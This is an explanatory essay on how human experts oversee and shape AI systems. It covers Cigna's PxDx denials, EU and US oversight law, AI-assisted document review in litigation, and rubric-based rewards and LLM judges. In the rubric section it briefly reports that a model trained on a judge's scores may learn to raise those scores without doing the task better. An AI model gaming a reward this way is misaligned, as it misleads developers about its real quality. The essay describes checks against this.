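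If the report is accurate, the doctors' review failed most of the five tests. The doctors saw no patient records and had no time to form a judgement. They had formal authority, because laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. But Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The report does not establish whether a doctor could have taken one claim out of a batch and approved it.

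Doctors did have influence elsewhere in the process. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, led the team that built the system and its list. In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, after officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. A doctor who had questioned that one entry could have affected more patients than a colleague who spent weeks examining single claims.

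The PxDx case shows why meaningful human control is a weaker standard than an intervention point for the expert who signs. PxDx may have tracked its designers' reasons very well, and its designers understood what it did, but the doctors who signed the denials could still have had almost no effect on the decisions.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer examined his record and found the test justified.

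Patients also sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their proposed class action to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves and three plaintiffs' other claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied both that its decisions broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

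One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, both sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court had not yet decided whether a signature of this kind counts as a doctor's review.

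### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an intervention point. Article 14 obliges suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 26(2) obliges the organisation using the system, such as a bank or hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

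These duties cover much of the checklist, but neither article expressly requires employers to give overseers enough time or to let them find out what an override achieved. Article 14 applies to a system in use, so it gives experts no say over the training data or the criteria. Sterz and colleagues criticise it for mixing very specific measures, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. They also note that the list includes interpreting outputs but not inputs, and that suppliers have to provide each measure only where it is appropriate and proportionate.

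The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes, postponed them to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, setting prices for life and health insurance, and helping courts to research and interpret facts and law.
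- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

Several of the systems described so far would probably fall outside both groups. Annex III covers the credit scores of individuals, so it would not cover the trade-credit model for business customers. It also does not list contract review by a law firm. For private insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing but does not clearly include a process for deciding claims after treatment, such as PxDx.

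Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

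In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank official's signature on the refusal therefore does not take the process outside Article 22 if the score effectively settled the matter. European data-protection authorities had already written in guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

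That comes close to asking whether a different judgment by the official would have changed the result. But the right belongs to the applicant, so a lender could comply by setting up a good appeals desk without giving its loan officers any more influence.

US federal law has no general counterpart and relies on rules for each field. Under a 2016 change to medical device law, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. This condition concerns what clinicians can see and gives them no right to correct the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so tools like those in the radiology study remain devices. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approach to some software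 that gives clinicians a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

US banking regulators' non-binding 2026 guidance on models is even weaker for a loan officer, because it gives no individual the power to change a score.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers who use generative AI to reasonably understand the tool's capabilities and limits, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. These rules apply to lawyers, not software vendors, so a lawyer may have a professional duty to check a tool whose maker has done little to make checking possible.

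### Responsibility without control

Critics of mandatory oversight object to this kind of mismatch. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

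Ben Green examined 41 policy documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that there is little evidence people can reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. Sterz and colleagues, like other critics, point out that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

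The Cigna denials illustrate part of the problem. A particular doctor signed Van Terheyden's letter, and its vague wording led him to suspect that she had taken little care over his case. If the reporting is accurate, the list had already determined the outcome. The doctor fits Elish's argument only partly, because she signed the letter and may have been able to refuse. But blaming only her would overlook the people who designed the process and measured her speed.

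In partial reply, Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. An employer therefore cannot make someone responsible just by calling her an overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will allow her to do her duty. But she has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and they may be the ones responsible if she could not have prevented an accident. Designers, in turn, are obliged to make such checks feasible.

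These replies establish who deserves blame, but an employer, a patient or a court can still blame the person who signed. Checking equipment may also be much harder for a loan officer than for a pilot, because the vendor can keep the model's workings secret.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that people can recognise when they lack control. But these results concern how the overseers saw their own part, and outsiders may judge them more harshly.

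*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes another response, which is for the software to reserve some stages for people, however capable the AI becomes, instead of relying on them to catch errors at the end. It calls these stages "non-delegable junctures". In analysing texts, for example, experts would select the domain knowledge, refine the coding categories and validate the findings with other people. They would then be responsible for work that they control. However, the proposal is a design pattern for one kind of research, and it does not show that experts would do these stages well or escape blame for the other stages.

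The objection is convincing against rules that a signature can satisfy. It is weaker against Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which at least makes the employer responsible for giving overseers authority and support. Green would go further and require evidence that a form of oversight works before an organisation relies on it. A bank could gather some of this evidence by inserting applications with known scoring errors into its loan officers' normal workload and counting how many errors they notice and reverse in the time they usually have.

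## Teaching a system by labelling examples

The mammogram labellers in the radiology study never found out how their labels affected the model. Interactive machine learning is meant to fix this by letting labellers see the model change as they work. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a way for experts to steer a model's behaviour directly, through an interface that needs no programming. The paper cites an early version by Fails and Olsen (2003), in which users corrected a model's mistakes by giving it new training examples.

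Suppose a bank's complaints officer wants to find every letter about overdraft fees. She marks ten letters, and the software re-sorts the rest. Letters about school fees appear near the top, so she marks a few as wrong and they move down the list. She has corrected the model without knowing anything about its weights. Park and colleagues caution that people untrained in machine learning can fit a model too closely to the examples in front of them, and that most projects still need data scientists to set up the system.

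### Finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit

Lawyers have worked roughly this way for more than a decade. In a US civil case, each side can send the other a "request for production" that describes the documents it wants. The recipient must make a reasonable search and hand over what matches, except privileged material such as confidential legal advice.

The search can be expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a Kansas case in which producing about 24,000 documents from a collection of 322,524 cost $791,700 in total. The court awarded payment for 3,620.9 hours of the lawyers' reading time.

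In technology-assisted review, software uses lawyers' judgements on some documents to rank or classify the others. Lawyers assess the result by its recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review finds, and its precision, the share of the selected documents that are relevant. A firm that handed over its whole archive would have perfect recall but very low precision.

The best-documented method is continuous active learning, which works as a loop:

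1. A lawyer runs a keyword search, and reviewers code a first batch of the results as relevant or not relevant.
2. The software trains a model on the coded documents and scores every other document by how likely it is to be relevant.
3. Reviewers code the highest-scoring documents that nobody has read yet.
4. The software adds these to the training set, discards the old model, trains a new one and ranks the remaining documents again.
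5. The loop continues until the lawyers decide that they have found enough.

The model can be simple. Cormack and Grossman (2014) used one that checks which four-character fragments occur in the first 30,000 characters of a document and adds up their weights, much as a credit scorecard adds up points (*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*).

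One test request was for everything a company had about fantasy football and betting on football. The first search was for "football" or the name "eric bass". A model trained on the results might learn that anything Eric Bass wrote is relevant. His ordinary business emails would then rise to the top of the list. Once a reviewer labelled them as not relevant, the next model would give his name less weight.

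This arrangement meets most of the tests for a usable intervention point. The reviewer sees the whole document, works in legal terms, and changes both what happens to that document and the order of the rest. She can judge the effect from the next batch but cannot see which fragments caused it.

Large document reviews often rely on junior contract lawyers to label documents, using a definition of relevance that someone more senior wrote. The senior lawyer can revise that definition during the review and have documents recoded, which changes how the system ranks them. Labelling therefore gives the senior lawyer control over the system, while a contract lawyer who thinks the definition is wrong can do little more than supply data.

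### How much reading the loop saves

Cormack and Grossman tested the method on eight review tasks, four from a public research exercise run in 2009 and four from real legal matters. They ran a simulation without live reviewers. Whenever the software needed a judgement, it received the one an earlier reviewer had made, including any mistakes. They measured recall against a separate set of more carefully checked judgements.

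They compared continuous active learning with a method in which the model was trained on randomly chosen documents and the simulated reviewer then read down the finished model's list. The table shows how many documents the reviewer had to read, in training and review together, to find 75 per cent of the relevant ones.

| Task | Documents in collection | Share relevant | Read with continuous active learning | Read with random training |
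|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 56,000 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 (football) | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 35,000 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Continuous active learning needed less reading than the random method on all eight tasks, even though the table gives the random method's result for whichever training set size turned out best.

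In a third method, reviewers label the documents the model is least sure of, then training stops and the model produces a final list. With the best number of training documents, this method performed nearly as well as continuous active learning, but lawyers would not know that number in advance. On task 201, stopping after 2,000 training documents instead of 5,000 raised the total number of documents to read from 7,000 to 237,000.

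The lawyer's opening search also mattered. When, on task 203, Cormack and Grossman replaced it with 1,000 random documents, only two were relevant. The model had so little to learn from that the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000.

Cormack had helped to develop the winning method, so the comparison was not independent. The simulated reviewer also always coded a given document the same way, unlike real people. But the experiment weakens the argument that a senior partner must code the training documents, since imperfect judgements from an ordinary first reading were enough.

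### Estimating what the lawyers missed

Somebody has to decide when to stop reviewing documents. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes several kinds of rule for this. Some end the review when a statistical test certifies a chosen level of recall, while others end it at the bend in the curve of relevant documents found, where further reading starts to turn up few more. Most of these rules count relevant documents regardless of what each one contains. In litigation, the decision is a legal one, because the rules of procedure require weighing the burden of more searching against its likely benefit.

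Lawyers can check a decision to stop reviewing by sampling the documents they left unread. Suppose a team has found 3,680 relevant documents and left 80,000 unread. It draws 1,500 of the unread documents at random, reads them and finds that 6 are relevant. This share, 0.4 per cent, is what lawyers call the elusion rate. At that rate, the team would have missed about 320 relevant documents among the 80,000. Estimated recall is therefore 3,680 ÷ (3,680 + 320), or 92 per cent.

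Six documents are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15 to 0.87 per cent, so the team may have missed roughly 120 to 690 relevant documents, and recall could be anywhere from 84 to 97 per cent. If the team sampled 6,000 unread documents and found 24 relevant ones, the recall estimate would still be 92 per cent, but the range would narrow to about 89 to 95 per cent.

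The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the person who read the 1,500 documents overlooked three relevant ones, the best estimate of recall would fall to about 88 per cent. Recall also counts every document equally, so missing 320 copies of a newsletter lowers it as much as missing 320 documents that include the email that would have decided the case.

### What courts accept

US courts have set no minimum recall. In Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review. In 2015 he wrote in Rio Tinto v. Vale that courts would permit it whenever the producing party wanted to use it. He added that the choice of the first training documents matters much less under continuous active learning. Grossman and Cormack quote this passage on their website.

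Later disputes have mostly been about validation. In 2024, according to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court in litigation against Uber ordered the company to disclose its recall but declined to say how high it should be. In 2025, the parties to a case about insulin prices agreed that the model had to be validated but argued about which documents the validation should cover. Courts ask for a reasonable, good-faith process, not perfection. As of 2021, no outside body certified tools or methods (Grossman, *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*).

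### When a language model reads the documents

Lawyers who use a language model can skip labelling training examples. They describe in a prompt what counts as relevant, and the model classifies each document. In early 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* warned that no authority had yet declared this use of generative AI reasonable.

In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a proposed class action in California, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that a tool called Relativity aiR would make the final decisions on relevance. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) reports that LinkedIn used no training set and that people checked samples from each category of the tool's decisions. That summer, the judge denied the plaintiffs' request for error rates and other performance measures because they had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced.

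Peck, who now practises at a law firm, regards the decision as an extension of his own 2012 ruling. But the decision is narrow. The plaintiffs never challenged the use of the tool itself, and according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, the order binds no other court.

Parties can agree to much more openness. A week later, another judge in the same district entered an agreed protocol in James v. Cerebras. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the protocol requires each side to disclose every prompt and report any change within three business days. It also sets an expected elusion rate (the share of documents excluded by the AI that are relevant) of no more than 3 per cent.

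That limit is less strict than it sounds, because in the worked example an elusion rate of 3 per cent would mean 2,400 missed documents and recall of only about 61 per cent. When few documents are relevant, the lawyers can learn little from a low elusion rate unless they also work out recall.

It is disputed whether language models find more relevant documents than the older tools. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR reached 88 per cent recall on 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation, against 64 per cent for Relativity's active-learning tool. An independent expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents, and the firm treated those judgements as correct.

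Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things. Contract lawyers had been able to veto the active-learning tool's selections, but nobody had vetoed aiR's. Once they applied the same rule to both tools, the advantage disappeared:

| Recall, judged against the expert | Contract lawyers have the final say | The tool has the final say |
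|---|---|---|
| Active-learning tool | 64% | 97% |
| aiR | 60% | 88% |

The contract lawyers' veto therefore greatly reduced recall with either tool, because they rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. But it also spared the other side many irrelevant documents. Using the active-learning tool without a veto would have meant handing over 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, when the expert's sample suggested that only about 7 per cent were relevant.

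Cormack and Grossman also trained a version of their own method on just 2,000 of the contract lawyers' judgements. It performed about as well as aiR and agreed with the expert slightly more often than the contract lawyers did. A model can average out a reviewer's occasional mistakes, but it will reproduce a mistake she makes consistently.

The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It covers one case and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential, and the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents. On its stricter setting, aiR agreed with the expert more closely than any alternative for which the paper reports agreement. The evidence supports little more than calling the methods comparable on this task.

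The bigger change for the lawyers is that their labels no longer teach the system, as they do under continuous active learning. In LinkedIn's process, lawyers code a sample only to test the system, and a lawyer who finds a mistake has to work out which words in the prompt to change.

### Passing on rules and reasons

A label leaves out the expert's reasons, so Park and colleagues built a tool called Ziva to collect those too. They first interviewed four data scientists, one of whom said an expert could spare perhaps an hour a week. Another, who worked on legal texts, found lawyers' explanations hard to follow without a legal background, and instead asked them to make the smallest change to a passage that would make its label wrong. These edits showed which words mattered to the label.

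Ziva picks a few varied examples from a large collection. The expert sorts them into topics, then justifies each label in one of five ways:

- highlighting the words that support it
- cutting the text down to the part that supports it
- editing the text until the label is wrong
- highlighting words and assigning them to one of her topics
- marking separately which words name the topic and which describe it

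Park and colleagues tried Ziva with 12 people in a lab and 88 online workers, using restaurant reviews because they assumed anyone can be an expert on restaurants. Lab participants took about 39 seconds per review to highlight words and 107 seconds to edit the text. Online workers who highlighted words felt more successful than those who shortened the text, but more stressed than those who edited it.

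Seven data scientists who looked at the results most liked the most detailed method, which marked topics and descriptions separately, and least liked plain highlighting. But when the researchers built simple rule-based models from ten justified reviews, the models based on the detailed method recognised only about 25 per cent of the positive reviews and 11 per cent of the negative ones in a test set of 2,000. Those based on highlighting recognised 89 per cent of the positive reviews and 3 per cent of the negative ones. Ten examples were too few to produce a usable model, and restaurant customers do not represent lawyers or doctors well.

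Experts can also state rules that each label many examples at once, an approach known as weak supervision. A lawyer might say that any email mentioning both "prepay" and a bank's name is probably relevant, and that any newsletter is probably not. Software applies the rules to the whole collection, settles conflicts between them (for instance, by a weighted vote), and trains a model on the resulting labels. One rule can replace days of reading, but a bad rule can quickly mislabel thousands of documents. In Snorkel, a well-known weak supervision tool, the rules are usually short pieces of code, so a lawyer would need a programmer's help to write them.

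Who acts on an expert's reasons matters as much as how the tool collects them. Ziva and CellSync both collect the expert's feedback, but the data scientist decides what to do with it and makes any changes. Shih, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) present CellSync in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion*. It turns a data scientist's code into plain summaries and small tables so that an expert can follow each change to the data and comment on it. In a trial with ten pairs, the experts generally found that it helped them understand the changes.

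### Disagreement, fatigue and unseen documents

People do not always label the same documents consistently. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by dividing the number of documents that both mark relevant by the number that at least one does. If two lawyers each mark 100 documents and have 50 in common, their overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. In the opioid data, the expert and the contract lawyers had an overlap of 0.32. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which professional reviewers had overlaps between 0.16 and 0.35. In another study they list, a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and the overlap between his two sets of judgements was between 0.60 and 0.81.

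A recall of 92 per cent therefore means that the system found 92 per cent of the documents a particular person would have called relevant. Even careful reviewers can have low overlap, because many documents are borderline. A team that trains a model on one lawyer's labels and tests it against another's may blame the software for a disagreement between the lawyers.

There is less evidence about tiredness. One teaching consultant in the chatbot study found the work too repetitive to do for long, but the simulated reviewers in the 2014 study could not tire. Cormack and Grossman suspected, but did not test, that continuous active learning would suit real people because it groups similar documents and shows the relevant ones early. This ordering also leaves mostly irrelevant documents for the end of a review, when a reviewer's attention is likely to slip.

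Finally, reviewers can label only the documents they are shown. Cormack and Grossman imagine a company with 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, where 1 per cent of each type is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, quite possibly none of them relevant, and the model might learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. They doubt that this error would persist under continuous active learning, but they do not report recall by document type.

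Keyword searches can create a larger blind spot if lawyers use them as a filter. The opening search in task C found only 26 per cent of the relevant documents. This did no harm as a starting point, because the model then searched the whole collection. If the lawyers had discarded everything the search missed, recall could never have passed 26 per cent. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to filter its documents before aiR processed any of them. The judge allowed this because the plaintiffs had not shown that the strings were deficient and because LinkedIn would otherwise have had to process several terabytes of data.

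A sample drawn only from the documents that passed such a filter cannot show what the filter removed. For reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a single validation sample from the full collection.

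## Writing the criteria by which a system is trained and judged

In a rubric, an expert writes down the reasons that a label leaves out, as a list of weighted criteria. A person or an LLM judge can then use the list to score any number of outputs. Developers can use the scores to choose between models. They can also train a model to score higher, which makes the expert's criteria part of the optimisation target.

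### How a rubric becomes a score

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A doctor writes three criteria for the answer:

- +5 if it warns that taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding
- +3 if it suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor about a safer painkiller
- −4 if it tells her to skip her warfarin while she takes the ibuprofen

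The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the most points an answer could earn:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

An answer can earn at most 8 points, 5 for the warning and 3 for the referral to a pharmacist. An answer that includes both and avoids the dangerous advice scores 8 ÷ 8 = 1. An answer that includes both but also gives the dangerous advice loses 4 points and scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.5. That still ranks above an answer that only gives the referral, which scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. If the doctor thinks the dangerous advice should outweigh everything else, she needs a larger penalty. With a penalty of 10 points, the dangerous answer would score (5 + 3 − 10) ÷ 8 = −0.25.

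*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for questions from finance and law, following HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test set for medicine. As the paper notes, the phrasing of a criterion can change the score. If a colleague replaced the doctor's penalty with +4 for *not* telling the patient to skip her warfarin, the score of an answer that gives only the bleeding warning would rise from 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 to 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. For some comparisons, *PRBench* therefore subtracts the lowest possible total from both the points earned and the maximum. Under the doctor's original rubric the lowest total is −4, so the answer scores (5 + 4) ÷ (8 + 4) = 0.75 with either wording.

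An LLM judge applies a rubric of this kind in four steps:

1. The judge receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion.
2. It returns a yes or no on whether the answer meets that criterion.
3. The software repeats this for every criterion and works out the score.
4. It averages the scores over all the questions in the set. In PRBench, an average below zero counts as zero.

The judge never has to decide how good an answer is overall, and an expert who disagrees with a score can look up which criterion caused it. But each criterion has to contain all the information needed to apply it. For example, a judge needs no legal knowledge to apply "says that the deadline is 30 days", but it can't reliably apply "gives the correct deadline" if it lacks the filing deadline for the claim.

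### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each one (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The method has been most successful where software can check the answer, as with math problems or programs that must pass a test. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a check as the simplest possible rubric, whose only criterion is that the output matches the known answer. Adding criteria extends the method to questions without one right answer.

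Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the chatbot writes four answers about ibuprofen, and the judge scores them with the doctor's original weights:

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Result after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warning, referral, skip the warfarin | 0.5 | +1.00 |
| B | Referral | 0.375 | +0.33 |
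| C | Referral | 0.375 | +0.33 |
| D | None | 0 | −1.67 |

The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, 0.3125, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.1875. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive result and less likely to write those with a negative one. In this group, training most strongly encourages answer A, which tells the patient to skip her warfarin. With a penalty of −10 instead of −4, answer A would get −1.41 and training would discourage it. A doctor who chose −4 without seeing a calculation like this could easily train the model to give advice she would never give.

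When every answer in a group has the same score, all the results are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is common with pass-or-fail rewards. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing and writes eight answers, the chance that all eight fail or all eight pass is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43 per cent. A rubric is more likely to give different scores to a poor answer and a slightly better one.

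In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager Vanguard get such a reward from a small amount of expert time. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search tool can find the right documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explain their grades. The developers turn the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning (weight 0.35), keeps names and other key details (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is well formed (0.15). An LLM judge gives 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, so a rewrite with marks of 2, 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.75. Before training starts, the developers check the judge's scores against the experts' grades.

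The final reward combines the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. The automatic measure counted for between 55 and 85 per cent of the reward. The researchers trained a small language model on about 79,000 questions and tested it on another 9,000:

| What the search tool received | Right document among the first three results |
|---|---|
| The user's question, unchanged | 71.9% |
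| Rewrite by a model without this training | 67.9% |
| Rewrite after training on a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% |
| Rewrite after training on the automatic measure alone | 71.9% |
| Rewrite after training on the automatic measure and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

Training with the rubric improved the model by about six percentage points over pass-or-fail training, which had hardly changed the model. The gain was only about two points over leaving the user's question unchanged.

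A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to raise those scores without doing the task better. Bansal and colleagues therefore had two other language models, neither given the rubric, grade the answers a system wrote from the retrieved documents. Adding the rubric raised the average grade from 0.743 to about 0.755 when the system used three documents. The improvement was small, but it appeared with both graders and at every weighting of the rubric.

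The experiment is weaker evidence for expert work than the paper's title suggests. It used Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, and no financial documents. The automatic part of the reward checks whether a document contains the known answer to a question, although the researchers describe their method as not needing one. A bank will rarely have known answers to its customers' questions. The researchers also didn't train a model on criteria written by an engineer alone, so part of the gain may come from having any sensible rubric.

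Rubrics can be useful even where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also reports that training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-scored open-ended questions worked better than training on either alone.

### Large rubrics by doctors, lawyers and financial professionals

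HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it has 48,562 criteria. PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, has 600 finance and 500 law questions, with 19,356 criteria in all.

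The 182 professionals who wrote PRBench based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. They placed each criterion on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then chose a weight between −10 and +10 within that step. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

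Independent experts later read the criteria and accepted 93.9 per cent as justified. This suggests that few criteria were wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the rubrics were complete, because someone assessing criteria one at a time may not notice that one is missing.

Akyürek and colleagues also checked the judge by having two experts and three language models mark which criteria two chatbots' answers met on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.60 with the two experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. The researchers chose o4-mini as the judge because it was cheap to run.

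The corresponding check for HealthBench involved 186 of its physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed their 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people who answered at random at that rate would agree in about 65 per cent of cases.

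Both checks also report macro F1, which balances missed criteria against wrongly credited ones, averages the results for "met" and "not met", and has a maximum of 1:

| Macro F1 | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) | 0.80 (o4-mini) |
| Experts with each other | 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme | 0.81 |

In both sets the judge agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. But the HealthBench check covers only 34 criteria that physicians had settled by consensus, so it provides little evidence about how well the judge applies the many thousands of others.

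The best model on PRBench scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the questions, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37, and either GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro came first. Models were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at getting the law or the figures right and showing their reasoning. These scores date from November 2025. Scores had already been rising steadily with newer models, so these results probably understate what the systems of late 2026 can do.

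*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. Their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than their average, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information. An average over thousands of criteria can hide these weaknesses, so a hospital should look at the scores for the situations it worries about most.

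### Where judges and experts disagree

LLM judges do less well when they have to supply the standards themselves. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Each group read 25 questions from its own field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers twice, the second time with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. The researchers later put the same questions to ten lay people per field.

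| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, so the judge with its ordinary instructions was only about halfway between guessing and the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The judge agreed much more closely with lay people, possibly because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences. A developer who tested it only against lay raters would have concluded that it worked well.

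Both the experts and the judge explained their choices. The experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that the judge often overlooked. One psychologist, for example, rejected an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge also tended to treat a detailed answer as a clear one, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could alarm an anxious reader.

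Instructing the judge to act as an expert did not reliably solve this. On questions about clarity in mental health, the instruction lowered the judge's agreement with the psychologists from 70 to 40 per cent, although each such category covered only about ten questions.

PRBench's better results may be due to its criteria. Its judge only had to look for points an expert had already identified, while the judge in the dietetics study had to identify what would matter to a dietitian. The two studies also used different models, fields and measures, so the comparison can't show how much the criteria helped. Agreement about whether an answer meets a criterion also doesn't show that the criteria describe a good answer.

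Borgohain and Mariathas cite a newer comparison in which a panel of language models had a slightly higher reliability score (0.47) than clinicians had with each other (0.43). They think the difference probably reflects the models' consistency rather than better judgement.

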